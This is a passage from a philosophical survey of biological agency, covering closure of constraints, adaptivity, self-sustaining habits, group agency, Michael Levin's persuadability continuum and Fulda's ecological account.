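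The constraints in the closed set make up the system, and all other constraints belong to its environment. A test tube constrains what happens to the bacteria inside it, but they do nothing to maintain the tube, so it is not part of them. Energy and matter constantly flow through the system, so closure does not mean isolation. No one could observe closure at a single instant, because the parts act and wear out at different rates. Montévil and Mossio say that a description of an adult mammal would have to cover everything from nerve signals that last a fraction of a second to the upkeep of bone, which takes a substantial part of the animal's life.

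Moreno and Mossio define agency in terms of closure, which describes how a system maintains itself. According to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, they identify agency with the constraints in the closed set whose function is to regulate the system's interactions with its surroundings. The standard example is the flagellum, which moves the cell towards food that sustains the whole set, including the flagellum itself. The goal of swimming is to maintain this organisation, and the conditions under which the organisation can exist are the norm.

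### Flames, hurricanes and the water cycle

Circular processes are common outside biology, so closure has to exclude most of them. In the water cycle, seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and flows back to the sea. Montévil and Mossio point out that clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, whereas a constraint has to shape a process without being changed by it. The ground and the sun do constrain the cycle, but the cycle doesn't maintain them, so it lacks closure.

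Hurricanes and flames are harder to exclude, because each has an overall pattern that shapes the movement of matter and helps to maintain itself. Barandiaran explains the difference with Bénard cells, which form when a layer of liquid is heated from below strongly enough to make it circulate in a regular pattern. The circulation carries the molecules along, and their movement keeps the circulation going. But no group of molecules makes a contribution of its own; the overall pattern is the only part, and it has only one function. Defenders of closure likewise say that flames and hurricanes have too little division of labour for different constraints to maintain one another.

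Critics reply that this depends on how finely someone describes the system. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure applies to many simple systems that nobody would call living, and other critics argue that even a candle flame has it on closer analysis. Such an analysis might start with the hot zone around the wick, which vaporises wax, and the rising current of air, which draws in oxygen. Each lasts much longer than any bit of wax or oxygen takes to pass through it. The hot zone sustains the current by heating the air, and the current sustains the hot zone by bringing oxygen, so they look like two constraints that maintain each other.

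A defender could answer that a constraint gives no energy to the process it shapes, whereas the hot zone vaporises wax by heating it. But Montévil and Mossio face a similar problem with the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood. They treat the chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells as part of the process and only the heart's architecture as the constraint. A critic could likewise treat the hot gas's energy as part of the process and only the hot zone's shape and position as the constraint. If the energy supply were interrupted, the heart's architecture would last longer than the flame's shape, but the definition requires only that a constraint stay the same at the relevant time scale.

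Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that critics such as Garson mistake the role of closure. Rider treats closure as a model that deliberately leaves out detail to be general, and that was never meant as a definition fitting all living things and nothing else. This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biologists, who can learn from a model even if it also fits some flames. It is less helpful to someone who wants a threshold for agency, since a threshold has to separate agents from non-agents.

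Besides closure, Moreno and Mossio require an autonomous system to regulate itself by changing its own constraints, and to act on its surroundings. A candle flame does neither when its wax runs low, so the case for excluding it is stronger if based on the absence of regulation than on the absence of closure.

### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Andreas Weber and Varela tried to derive an organism's purposes from autopoiesis, the self-production that Maturana and Varela had described in cells. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production is not enough on its own. Because it either continues or stops, he objected, it explains the difference between living and dying but not between better and worse for a system that is still alive.

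A cell surrounded by food and a cell that has nearly used up its reserves are equally autopoietic, because both are still producing themselves. The second cell is nearer to death, but nothing in the definition of autopoiesis implies that it registers the shortage or responds to it. It might carry on as before until its network failed. A cell could even survive many disturbances passively, because its chemistry happens to tolerate them.

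This cell lacks *adaptivity*. In Di Paolo's definition, an adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment when it gets close enough to the limits of its viability. It distinguishes tendencies towards those limits from tendencies away from them, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones. A cell that swims off when its reserves are falling does this. Because the definition considers where the system is heading as well as its current state, one living state can be worse for the system than another.

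Di Paolo's account sets a threshold for agency, with degrees above it. Tomczyk (2024) notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Di Paolo treats autopoiesis as all-or-nothing and adaptivity as a matter of degree. On this account, a self-producing system with no adaptivity is not an agent, while adaptive systems can differ widely in how many dangers they detect and how well they deal with them.

Adaptivity also helps answer an objection that Fulda raises against Moreno and Mossio. An animal can try to catch an insect, or to cool itself slightly, and fail without dying. If its goals were only what it needs to exist, these would not be failures. A defender of adaptivity can say that missing a meal leaves the animal worse off because it brings starvation closer, even if starvation is far off. This reply doesn't cover pursuits that make no difference to survival, and people have many of those.

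To be adaptive, a system must have limits beyond which it would cease to exist, and it must be able to stay within them. This definition does not include metabolism, so anything that sustains itself and has such limits could in principle be adaptive. That allows for the wider view that an agent need not be alive.

### From protocells towards people

Barandiaran traces agency from simple chemistry upwards. Chemical networks can go further than Bénard cells because a molecule's shape affects which reactions it joins, so different molecules can contribute differently. If a new molecule appears by chance and speeds up the reactions that produce it, its concentration rises and the molecule persists in the network. A network can therefore acquire parts with distinct roles without anyone designing them.

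A protocell adds a membrane, which Barandiaran treats as a candidate for the minimal case of regulating an interaction. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst but fast enough to keep its reactions going. On this account, controlling the flow of food through a membrane and swimming towards food are both ways a system changes its exchanges with its surroundings to meet its own needs, though most people would more easily recognise the swimming as an action.

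Barandiaran finds similar organisation at larger scales, in networks of genes, tissues, ant colonies and the electrical activity of brains. He holds that human agency follows the same logic, and that people's abstract reasons cannot be cleanly separated from the bodies and societies in which they arise. He only sketches his account of human autonomy and leaves the details for elsewhere. His argument is therefore much stronger on how a protocell could have needs than on how a person comes to act for reasons that have little to do with staying alive.

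He also accepts that the lower end of the route has no sharp boundary. Some thunderstorms, and certain chemical spots that form when substances react and spread, have distinct parts that all help to keep the whole going. Both can develop individual histories, but they are usually short-lived, adapt very little and leave behind nothing that could reproduce them. Barandiaran places them between simple self-organisation and the organisation found in living things. This doesn't commit him to counting the storm as an agent, because he still requires an agent to regulate its interactions for its own sake.

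### Habits that keep themselves going

A person who bites her nails does so partly because she has done it so often, and each time the habit becomes a little more entrenched. If she stopped for long enough, it would fade. *Sensorimotor autonomy* is self-maintenance of this kind, in patterns of behaviour instead of in the body's chemistry. Its defenders argue that it can give rise to norms that metabolism does not explain. Lighting a cigarette, for instance, harms a smoker's body but sustains her habit. If survival were the only standard, her smoking would be just a mistake, yet it succeeds at something that matters to how she organises her day.

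The main evidence that behaviour could sustain itself comes from computer models. Their forerunner was Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo's 2010 simulation of bacteria without sensors. It showed that a metabolism could guide behaviour, but not that only a metabolism could guide it in this way.

In 2014, Egbert and Barandiaran built a model of habits in a simulated robot. The robot's sensor readings and motor settings at any moment define a point in an abstract space, so a stretch of behaviour is a path through that space. The robot's controller, which they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, keeps records of these paths. Each record holds a location, the direction in which the robot's state was changing there, and a weight. The weight falls steadily over time and rises whenever the robot's state passes close to that location again. The controller sets the motors by combining the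 records near the robot's present state, giving heavier records more influence. As a result, the robot becomes more likely to repeat paths it takes often, while the records of abandoned paths lose their influence.

The researchers gave the controller no goal or reward, but under certain conditions the robot settled into patterns that kept themselves going. Different environments led to different patterns. These patterns extended beyond the controller. The records guided the robot's movements, the movements changed what it sensed, and the resulting combination of sensing and movement renewed the records. Removing a light around which a pattern had formed could make the pattern break down even though the controller was undamaged.

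The model shows that behaviour can have the circular organisation that the wider view requires, with processes that support one another and decline without that support, but it doesn't show that human habits work this way. It is also unclear whether the decline is real precariousness, because the weights fall under a rule the programmers wrote, and an engineer could save a copy of the records and restore the habit after it had faded. The bacterial simulation has the same limitation because a simulated cell that starves is a set of numbers, and the computer running it doesn't decay. Simulations can show what kind of organisation would produce norms in a physical system, but they can't settle whether that system has to be alive.

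Egbert later applied the conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity to a simple robot with this kind of controller. He argued that specific structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their own viability. The candidate for agency is the self-sustaining pattern rather than the robot, because the robot's body does not sustain itself and so fails the individuality condition. The body would survive if the pattern disappeared.

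Egbert also compared how these patterns adapt with two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis, one independent of metabolism and one driven by it. The comparison bears on whether a habit regulates anything. A bacterium steered by its metabolism is responding to its own condition. But a habit might recover from a disturbance only because the surroundings happen to lead the robot back to a familiar path, in which case the recovery would be due largely to the environment.

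Persistence through use is not enough for agency. A footpath across a field lasts because people walk on it, and they walk on it because it is there, but the path doesn't do anything. If a habit is different, it must be because the habit, or a network of habits, can change its interactions when it is at risk.

A defender of the stricter view can add that a person's habits depend on a body that they do not produce. Nail-biting doesn't build muscles or supply them with energy, so on this view it belongs to an organism that is already an agent and is not another agent itself. Supporters of the wider view can reply that a bacterium also depends on things it doesn't make, such as the sugar in its pond. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because the bacterium turns the sugar into its own parts, while the habit uses muscles and nerves that the organism maintains.

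### Groups, and people with their machines

Tomczyk considers two further kinds of candidate that have living parts but are not alive as wholes. One is the extended cognitive system, an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. When a person works out a problem with a computer, each may continually affect what the other does next, and the two may count as a single system. Tomczyk argues that such a system can meet Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions because it forms to do something the person could not do alone, is the source of its own activity, and pursues a value that comes from inside it.

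She grants that the human being is responsible for meeting all three conditions, but holds that it doesn't matter where in the system they are met. This is hard to reconcile with the definition she is using, on which the parts of an agent sustain one another and would run down if separated. The computer stays intact when the person goes home, and the person manages without it. The person also had the goal before sitting down at the computer. It seems simpler to say that a living agent has used a tool, and to call the whole system an agent only when neither part could continue without the other.

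Tomczyk argues in part that observers have some freedom in choosing which system to study. She cites Fred Cummins, who reconsiders the kitten whose mother warms it. If an observer treats the family of cats as one system, the source of the interaction is inside it. But choosing to study a larger system does not make that system an individual. The kitten depends on its mother, but she could live without it. Montévil and Mossio's account requires two organisms to depend on each other before they can form a larger closed system, so it would treat the kitten and its mother as two systems.

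Groups of people are more promising candidates for agency. A company can collapse while its former employees do well elsewhere, so its conditions of existence seem to differ from theirs. Barandiaran includes governments among the systems that really have the powers of agents. Tomczyk reaches a similar conclusion about some groups, arguing that their members' relationships create norms that in turn keep the group together. She borrows the example of a queue from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass. The people in a queue can together make strangers wait their turn, which none of them could do alone. Tomczyk admits that it is difficult to ascribe a goal to a queue, so the example is better evidence that groups have effects of their own than that they are agents.

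John Mingers objects that groups do not produce themselves. A cell makes its components, but a club doesn't make its members, who can also leave or belong to several clubs at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had offered a way around this problem by treating communications, rather than people, as the components of a social system. On his account, one communication leads to another, and the system determines what can count as a communication within it. Mingers replies that Luhmann fails to explain how communications arise from interactions between individuals. This is a serious objection, because somebody has to write and read the messages.

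Montévil and Mossio use direct dependence to keep many groups from counting as single closed systems. In their example, some members of a group hunt and others cook. All of them benefit, but hunting presumably maintains the others only indirectly, because the food must go through further processes before it becomes part of anyone's body. The group therefore has a looser kind of closure than an organism. Montévil and Mossio say this needs a more detailed analysis. It is not obvious that the number of intervening steps should matter so much, since a cell's flagellum also contributes to the cell's other parts only through a series of steps.

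Tomczyk concludes that a system can be an agent without being alive as a whole, though she acknowledges that in her examples the living parts are directly responsible for meeting the asymmetry and normativity conditions. The examples therefore count against the claim that every agent is an organism, but they do not show that an agent could have no living parts, a question Tomczyk leaves open.

### What a non-living agent would need

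On the stricter view, something is not an agent if others make and repair all its material parts, however skilfully it behaves. But an agent need not be natural or made of any particular material. Chemists might assemble a protocell that maintains its own membrane and reactions, and it could be an agent although people had made it. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some chemical systems outside biology might have closure, and they say that a system with closure need not be an organism. To be an agent, a machine would have to produce and maintain its own working parts. Many people would then call it alive, so the claim that every agent is alive may be true partly because of how people use the word "alive".

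On the wider view, a machine could be the basis of an agent without its own metabolism. Engineers might build a robot, charge it and replace its worn parts, while a network of habits formed in its behaviour and regulated the robot's interactions in ways that sustained the network. The network would be the agent, and it would rely on the engineers for its hardware much as a person's habits rely on her body. Tomczyk adds that the designers of an artificial agent could not specify it completely, because they would have to leave it considerable room to produce and maintain itself.

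The two views therefore differ on whether a self-sustaining pattern in a machine that people maintain is an agent. For Moreno and Mossio it is not, because it lacks the material self-maintenance from which an agent's norms come. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Egbert can accept it as an agent if it would die out once its processes stopped supporting one another, and if it can act to prevent this.

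## The case for a continuum with no cut-off

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks we need experiments, not just a definition, to settle whether a pattern in a machine is an agent. He would test whether the best way to change the machine's behaviour is to rewire it, give it a new target, train it or reason with it. Levin (2022) developed this idea into a continuum account in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He writes about "cognition" and "Selves" as often as about agency, but he uses "cognition" to mean whatever processing connects perception with action. Most of his argument does not concern consciousness.

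Levin argues that development and evolution are both gradual. Every person began as an egg cell, which biologists can describe as chemistry, and grew by small steps into someone with plans and memories. Likewise, no animal with "true" cognition had parents with none. Levin concludes that it is hopeless to look for a line between real cognition and "just physics", and adds that engineers can now build hybrids of cells and machines to fill any gap. He allows for transitions at which new abilities appear, and he does not rank all systems in a single order, because they differ in memory, foresight and the scale of their goals. For example, a bacterium follows local gradients, and a dog cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks, but some people devote their lives to enormous causes.

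Gradual change does not show that any agency was present at the start. A child learns to read gradually, but a newborn cannot read at all. Levin needs evidence about cells and molecules to show that agency extends down to them. He accepts this, since he holds that experiment, not philosophy, should settle how much agency a system has.

Levin also denies that a system's material or origin can decide the question. Parts of neurons' machinery existed before neurons did, and living things solved problems before they had brains. If evolution can produce minds by trial and error, he sees no reason engineers could not produce them too. Threshold theorists can accept much of this, but they still require an agent to sustain itself, whoever or whatever made it.

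### Persuadability

*Persuadability* is Levin's measure of which kind of intervention changes a system's behaviour most efficiently. It compares the prediction and control that an approach provides with the effort and knowledge it requires. To change what a mechanical clock does, someone has to alter its parts and know in detail how they work. Someone can change what a thermostat does by turning the dial, without knowing how the heating will reach the new setting. An animal responds to rewards and punishments, so its trainer does not need to know how it stores or revises its goals. A person may change her whole way of life because of an argument.

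Levin uses a pigeon to show how much effort the right approach can save. Suppose someone wants a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer controlling its neurons would have to read the visual signals in its brain, classify them, and drive other neurons to make it walk to a button and press it. Levin does not expect anyone alive today to see this done. But a trainer can get the same result with rewards, because the pigeon's nervous system works out the details.

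This scale includes the thermostat, though it ranks low. Levin argues that human goals must have evolved from something more primitive, and proposes simple circuits that hold a setpoint as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity.

Levin's best evidence from living tissue also involves setpoints. Planarian flatworms can regrow a complete body from a fragment. Researchers have produced two-headed worms by altering the pattern of voltages across the tissue. When they cut up these worms, the pieces grew back with the wrong number of heads, although nobody had changed their genes or intervened again. Levin interprets this as rewriting a target and leaving the cells to reach it. He and his colleagues also made tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. As the tadpoles matured, these organs took unusual routes, sometimes overshooting and turning back, and the animals tended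 to become largely normal frogs. If the organs had only repeated a fixed series of movements, they would have ended up in the wrong places.

### Training a network of genes

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes whose products increase or reduce one another's activity. Biologists usually try to change such a network by altering the genes or the connections between them. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) asked whether stimulation alone could change a network, as it changes an animal during training.

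The researchers took 35 published models of gene, protein and other biochemical networks, each a set of equations for how the levels of its components change over time. In each model, they tried every way of assigning three roles to the components. One component was the response, and a second had to affect it from the start, as food made Pavlov's dogs salivate. The third had to have no effect at first, like the bell. The researchers stimulated the second and third components together, usually by raising them to 100 times their normal level, and then stimulated the third alone. If it now changed the response, they counted this as associative memory. The equations stayed the same throughout, but after training the network had settled into a different pattern of activity.

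Biswas and colleagues tested for five kinds of memory, including this one, and found at least one in all but four of the networks. Three of those four had fewer than four components. Most of the memories did not fade over long periods, and randomly constructed networks behaved differently. If real cells work like this, doctors might be able to train a cell to respond to a safe drug as it already responds to a dangerous one. They might also find dosing patterns that stop a drug from losing its effect.

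These results come from equations, though, not from cells. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes an older study reporting that *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, learned to avoid a vibration that experimenters had paired with electric shocks. But that experiment did not rule out simpler explanations, such as the shocks having made the cell more sensitive in general.

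Memory in this sense is also a modest achievement. Biswas and colleagues compare the simplest kind to a latch, an electronic circuit that stays on after the signal that switched it on has gone. Associative memory is more impressive, but the researchers needed a full set of equations to find out which components of the networks to stimulate. A trainer can teach a pigeon without any theory of its brain, and this difference matters for persuadability. Training the networks would require less knowledge later if doctors could use the results without the equations.

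### What Levin adds to Dennett

Levin describes his approach as a variant of Dennett's intentional stance. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) explains Dennett's proposal that an observer should interpret a system as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting the system's behaviour from the laws that govern its smallest parts, whereas taking the intentional stance means ignoring those parts and treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Levin and Dennett also wrote a 2020 essay together on cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas", which is listed in the Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*.

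Levin's main addition is to consider control as well as prediction. An observer can predict that a pigeon will peck at seeds without knowing whether it can learn, but anyone who tries to train it will find out. Levin also puts many steps between physics and rational agency, so a researcher can ask, without attributing beliefs to a flatworm's tissue, whether it has a target that an experimenter can rewrite. Because he takes into account the effort and knowledge that each approach requires, he can explain why training is the better way to control a pigeon even if its neurons determine everything it does.

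### The cost of refusing to attribute agency

Many scientists follow Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology for preferring simpler, mechanistic explanations to mental ones. Levin objects that the rule guards against only one kind of mistake. In his view, "teleophobia", the fear of attributing purposes, leads researchers to miss abilities that are there.

Levin's main example is medicine. In a November 2025 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he considers how to make a patient's cells regrow a lost limb. Doctors could try to manage every molecular event, or look for a signal that gets the cells to build a limb without specifying the details. He says most specialists would dismiss the second option without testing it. If they are wrong, patients will go without a treatment that might have worked. He also sees a moral risk, since people who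 underestimate a system may mistreat it.

This is a strong argument for trying the methods of behavioural science on cells and tissues, but a weaker one for calling them agents, because a biologist could test whether a gene network can be trained without believing that it has any agency. Levin answers that categories influence what people try. Researchers who believe that only animals with brains can learn will regard an attempt to train a tissue as a category error, and he reports that people tell him this "all the time". He also has a partial answer to DiFrisco and Gawne, who object that explaining behaviour by "agency" is circular. Placing a tissue at the thermostat's level suggests looking for a stored target and trying to change it, although it does not explain how the tissue regrows a head.

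### What the thermos shows

Levin does not want to attribute agency to everything. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but saying that it "knows" which to do explains its behaviour no better than basic thermodynamics does, and does not help anyone build a better one. By contrast, Newton's laws alone will not predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go, so an observer needs a model of how it navigates and what goals it has. Levin also warns against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats or simple AI systems, because doing so does not improve prediction or control.

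*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives a similar reason for restraint. Someone who sees a hidden intention behind every event will predict them badly. According to the essay, observers attribute purposes only where they see no obvious source of order, or where that source would be too demanding to represent.

The guard deals well with the thermos, but the thermostat is harder because an engineer with a wiring diagram can predict everything it does without mentioning goals. A householder who has never seen the diagram can still predict the room's temperature from the setting and change it by turning the dial. Talk of goals therefore passes Levin's test because it makes prediction and control easier, even though it adds nothing to what the engineer already knows. It works because the thermostat detects and corrects departures from a setpoint. Whether that amounts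 to having a goal is disputed, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* treats the choice of what counts as meaningful goal-pursuit as one of the commitments that make up a reference frame.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, explain what a threshold theorist thinks is missing. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. If an observer could establish agency just by identifying a state that a system prefers, the concept would no longer distinguish norms the system generates from functions a user gives it. They direct this criticism at accounts that equate agency with robust goal-directedness. Surprisingly, they include Barandiaran and colleagues, whose normativity condition exists to make this distinction, so the criticism fits Levin's thermostat much better.

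Persuadability would put the solar-powered robot and the cell with the same equation at the same point on the continuum. An experimenter could lure the robot with light and the cell with sugar, and could predict both paths equally well by supposing that each was trying to keep its store above 1. However, only the cell falls apart when its store runs out. Levin's experiments could reveal this difference, but his measure doesn't count it as a difference in agency.

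Levin ranks the thermostat above the clock because an outsider can easily reset its goal, but to Barandiaran and Egbert this suggests that the goal was never the thermostat's own. The flatworm is less of a problem for them, because its cells continue to maintain themselves however many heads they build.

An observer may also predict a system's behaviour successfully without knowing which goal it has. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, assumes that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. For example, a bacterium could be interpreted as seeking a certain chemical or as trying to keep its metabolism going. In many environments, both interpretations would predict the same path. Intervention, which Levin emphasises, helps here because an experimenter can add an attractant that the bacterium cannot metabolise,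 as Adler did, and see where it swims. But no intervention can distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every situation.

Levin sometimes relies on more than efficient control. He says that a system at the top of the scale must be able to understand arguments and be moved by them, "not merely triggered by signals". Someone can change what a system does with very little effort by using either a password or a good argument, so efficiency alone does not distinguish them. An experimenter would also have to check whether the system rejected bad arguments and applied good ones to new cases. These checks would still be experimental, but they would test how the system works, not just how easy it is to influence.

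Better prediction and control therefore show that a system has an organisation that can be described economically in terms of goals, but not that the goals belong to the system in the sense that threshold theorists care about. Levin can reply that having a goal, at its simplest, is just having this kind of organisation. That position is coherent, but it is a claim about what goals are, and the experiments do not establish it.

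### An observer who is already an agent

Threshold theorists also object that persuadability makes agency depend on someone who predicts and controls the system. That person is already an agent, so the account seems to presuppose the agency it should explain, and it may again face the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues describe.

Some people who take Dennett's approach accept that agency depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as an optional way of describing a system rather than as inherent properties of it, and *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* concludes that "the interesting part of agency is the observer". Levin similarly thinks that estimates of a system's intelligence reveal as much about the observer as about the system.

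But he also replies that treating a system as an agent can greatly improve prediction and control "by recognizing the true features" of that system. If it had no such features, the approach would fail, as it does with the thermos. One way to develop the reply is to compare persuadability with solubility, which exists whether or not anyone tests for it. People find out whether sugar is soluble by putting it in water, but a lump that nobody ever puts in water is soluble too. Similarly, pigeons could learn before there were any people to train them.

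This answers the threat of a regress only for the ability to learn. Persuadability depends on more than that, including the effort and knowledge each approach requires, which change with technology. If engineers invented an easy way to control a pigeon's neurons, rewiring might become more efficient than training, and the pigeon would move towards the clock's end of the scale without itself changing. Levin would presumably say that it could still learn. In that case its agency must consist in abilities like learning, and persuadability is only evidence of them. He would then have to explain which abilities count and why, which is the question threshold theorists try to answer.

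Levin also says that the observer can be the system itself, since an agent tries to predict and control its own behavior, so no outside observer is needed. But a cell that monitors its own condition and acts on what it detects does much of what Di Paolo means by adaptivity, so on this reading the two accounts are more similar than they seem.

### Levin's statements since 2025

Levin still rejects thresholds. When Lex Fridman asked him in November 2025 about the line between systems with minds and systems without them, he answered, "I don't believe in any such line." He compared it to the legal line between children and adults. Courts need a fixed age, but nothing special happens on a person's eighteenth birthday, and car rental companies, which look at accident statistics, use an age of about 25. In a more recent interview with Thought Economics, he calls a continuum the "null hypothesis",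 meaning that anyone who believes in a sharp category has to argue for it.

Levin now describes his own claims differently. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay from 2025, he says that mental and mechanical terms propose ways of interacting with a system rather than state what it is. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a body as a machine and a psychotherapist does not, but neither has the one correct view. Levin denies that this means "anything goes", because some proposals work better than others. The idea is not wholly new, since he called agency observer-dependent in 2022, and Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) describes him as an instrumentalist by his own admission. But this view makes his reply about "true features" harder to defend. If calling a tissue goal-directed does not state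 what the tissue is, then the success of that description cannot show that the tissue has goals. He is not always so cautious, and the abstract of *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (Levin and Watson, 2025) refers to "goal-driven intentional living agents" without qualification.

A newer measure might make Levin's account depend less on the experimenter. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes biological intelligence by how efficiently a system searches a space of possible solutions. Unlike persuadability, which is about how easily somebody else can direct the system, search efficiency is about how well the system solves its own problems.

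Levin has also extended the continuum to very simple software. He told Thought Economics that bubble sort, a sorting method of about six lines of code, shows something like delayed gratification, although nobody programmed it to. He concludes that even such simple algorithms are "already on the spectrum". By his own test, the researchers' surprise at this behaviour should not be enough to attribute any agency to the algorithm. Describing the behaviour as delayed gratification would have to make it easier to predict or control, and anyone with the code and the list can already predict every step by running it.

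He is more cautious about current AI than this might suggest. In the 2025 essay he largely agrees that the machines built so far are unlike living things, whose parts pursue their own goals at every scale, though he expects this to change soon. He told Thought Economics that a large language model may have some kind of mind, but that its words could be unrelated to that mind because its makers force it to talk. He does not know how closely the two match, and says researchers need principled criteria for recognising minds before they argue about AI. This complicates persuadability, which would seem to put a system that responds to reasons in plain English near the human end of the scale. If the system's words may be unrelated to its mind, persuading it with words may not show what kind of mind it has.

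*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) turns Levin's continuum into a programme for measuring AI systems. It proposes giving each system controlled tests in varied contexts, checking that the results are reliable and valid, and building a profile of its dispositions over time. The profile replaces a "category gate" that systems either pass or fail. Researchers, including threshold theorists, could use such profiles to compare AI systems without first agreeing on whether any of them is an agent.

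## Positions between the two: real agency with a lower or blurred boundary

Several theorists accept neither the threshold view that agency depends on self-maintenance nor Levin's view that it depends on how readily someone can change a system's behaviour. Most of them regard agency as a real feature of some systems, whether or not anyone predicts or controls those systems. But they either leave self-maintenance out of the definition or deny that a sharp line separates agents from everything else.

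### Goals, repertoires and affordances

The philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda define agency by how a system deals with its surroundings, not by how its parts sustain one another. Fulda calls this the ecological account.

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. An amoeba hunting *Paramecium* follows its prey in much the same way, but by chemical sensing. Fulda calls such behaviour persistent, because the predator keeps heading for its prey despite disturbances, and plastic, because it changes course when the old course would no longer work. Another single-celled organism, *Stentor roeseli*, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

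On this definition, an agent is a system that favours some of its possible responses over others, in light of its affordances, in pursuit of its goals. A *goal* is a state that the system tends to reach and maintain, persistently and plastically, across a range of conditions. The system's *repertoire* is the set of its possible responses. An *affordance* is a property of the system and its environment taken together that helps or hinders the system in using its repertoire to reach its goals.

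A bacterium in a glucose gradient has the goal of getting nourishment. Its repertoire includes many sequences of runs and tumbles, and the glucose is an affordance that biases it towards a sequence leading to more glucose. Glucose has the same molecular structure whether or not any bacteria exist, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, so the affordance depends on both the molecule and the bacterium.

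Fulda argues that the cell's molecular mechanism explains how a particular tumble happened but not why the bacterium would have acted differently if that pathway had failed or the glucose had been elsewhere. The goal of reaching glucose explains this, because the bacterium tends to do whatever its circumstances require to get there. The goal also provides a standard for whether a response is appropriate. Experimenters can check for a goal by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the response changes to suit them.

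DiFrisco's reply about the hare applies here too. A complete account of the mechanism would also cover what the bacterium would do in other circumstances. Fulda's better argument is that the cheetah and the amoeba share almost no machinery, so describing either mechanism would miss what their hunting has in common.

None of the three definitions mentions self-maintenance, though it still plays a background role. Fulda says that he and the self-maintenance theorists both have organisms in mind, which he understands as self-maintaining. Walsh, Sonia Sultan and the biologist Armin Moczek define biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own "persistence, maintenance, and function", according to Quanta Magazine. *What does it mean to be an agent?* combines the two approaches more openly. It grades systems by how well they identify and use features of their surroundings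 as affordances, but also holds that agents create their affordances through self-maintaining activity.

The ecological account also reverses the order used by Barandiaran and colleagues, who treat individuality as a precondition of agency. In *Agential Autonomy and Biological Individuality* (2023), Fulda proposes that biological individuals are autonomous agents, so biologists could count the individuals in a mass of living material by counting the agents in it. He allows that the agents might be cells, colonies or swarms.

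Fulda's ecological account accommodates a neutrophil chasing a bacterium more easily than the three conditions do. A cheetah hunts to feed itself, but a neutrophil engulfs bacteria to protect the body it belongs to. If a norm has to come from the system's own need to continue, the hunt seems to follow the body's norm rather than the neutrophil's. The ecological account requires only the pattern of pursuit, and the neutrophil's pursuit is as persistent and plastic as the cheetah's.

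The same feature makes artifacts hard to exclude. A guided missile corrects its course when its target swerves, and could reach it by many paths. Fulda says that missiles and thermostats have only derivative goals, given to them by their designers, whereas an agent's goals are intrinsic. But he doesn't mention a goal's origin in any of his three definitions, and the ecological account is designed to treat the inside of the system as a black box. He says that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are present in the way it deals with its surroundings, but a missile's goal is present in its behaviour in the same way. To exclude the missile, he needs some further fact about its origin or organisation, and threshold theorists use organisation to exclude it.

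### Fulda's two stages and the example of viscosity

Fulda thinks a scientific account of agency must do two things. It must show what in the physical world makes agency possible, without using words such as "goal", and it must show that biologists need such words to explain what organisms do. In his view, Moreno and Mossio have done the first, and the ecological account does the second.

He proposes combining them in two stages. Biologists would first identify agency by its pattern of behaviour, using the ideas of goal, repertoire and affordance. They would then look for the physical organisation that produces this pattern, with closure of constraints as a likely candidate. The second stage explains how a bacterium can be an agent but does not define agency. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, include the organisation in the definition.

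Fulda models his approach on viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Viscosity has a physical basis, since friction between molecules produces it. Yet honey, water and milk all have viscosity although their molecules are very different, and physicists who model their flow treat each of them as a continuous substance. No particular number of molecules is necessary and sufficient for the concept to apply. Some cases are clear and others borderline, and we can tell them apart only by how the substance behaves. By contrast, an atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons. Fulda criticises self-maintenance theorists for defining agency as if it were like oxygen.

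He also describes how physicists use two theories to explain superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance. One explains how electrons pair up inside the material, and the other describes the large-scale behaviour and leaves out most of the detail about the electrons. Fulda wants biologists to use closure and the ecological account in the same way.

Viscosity is a good counterexample to the idea that a real property must have a sharp boundary, but it doesn't support a continuum without a lower end. A single water molecule has no viscosity at all, while a glass of water clearly has some. Similarly, a rock could lack agency entirely even if nobody could say which of the first protocells had it.

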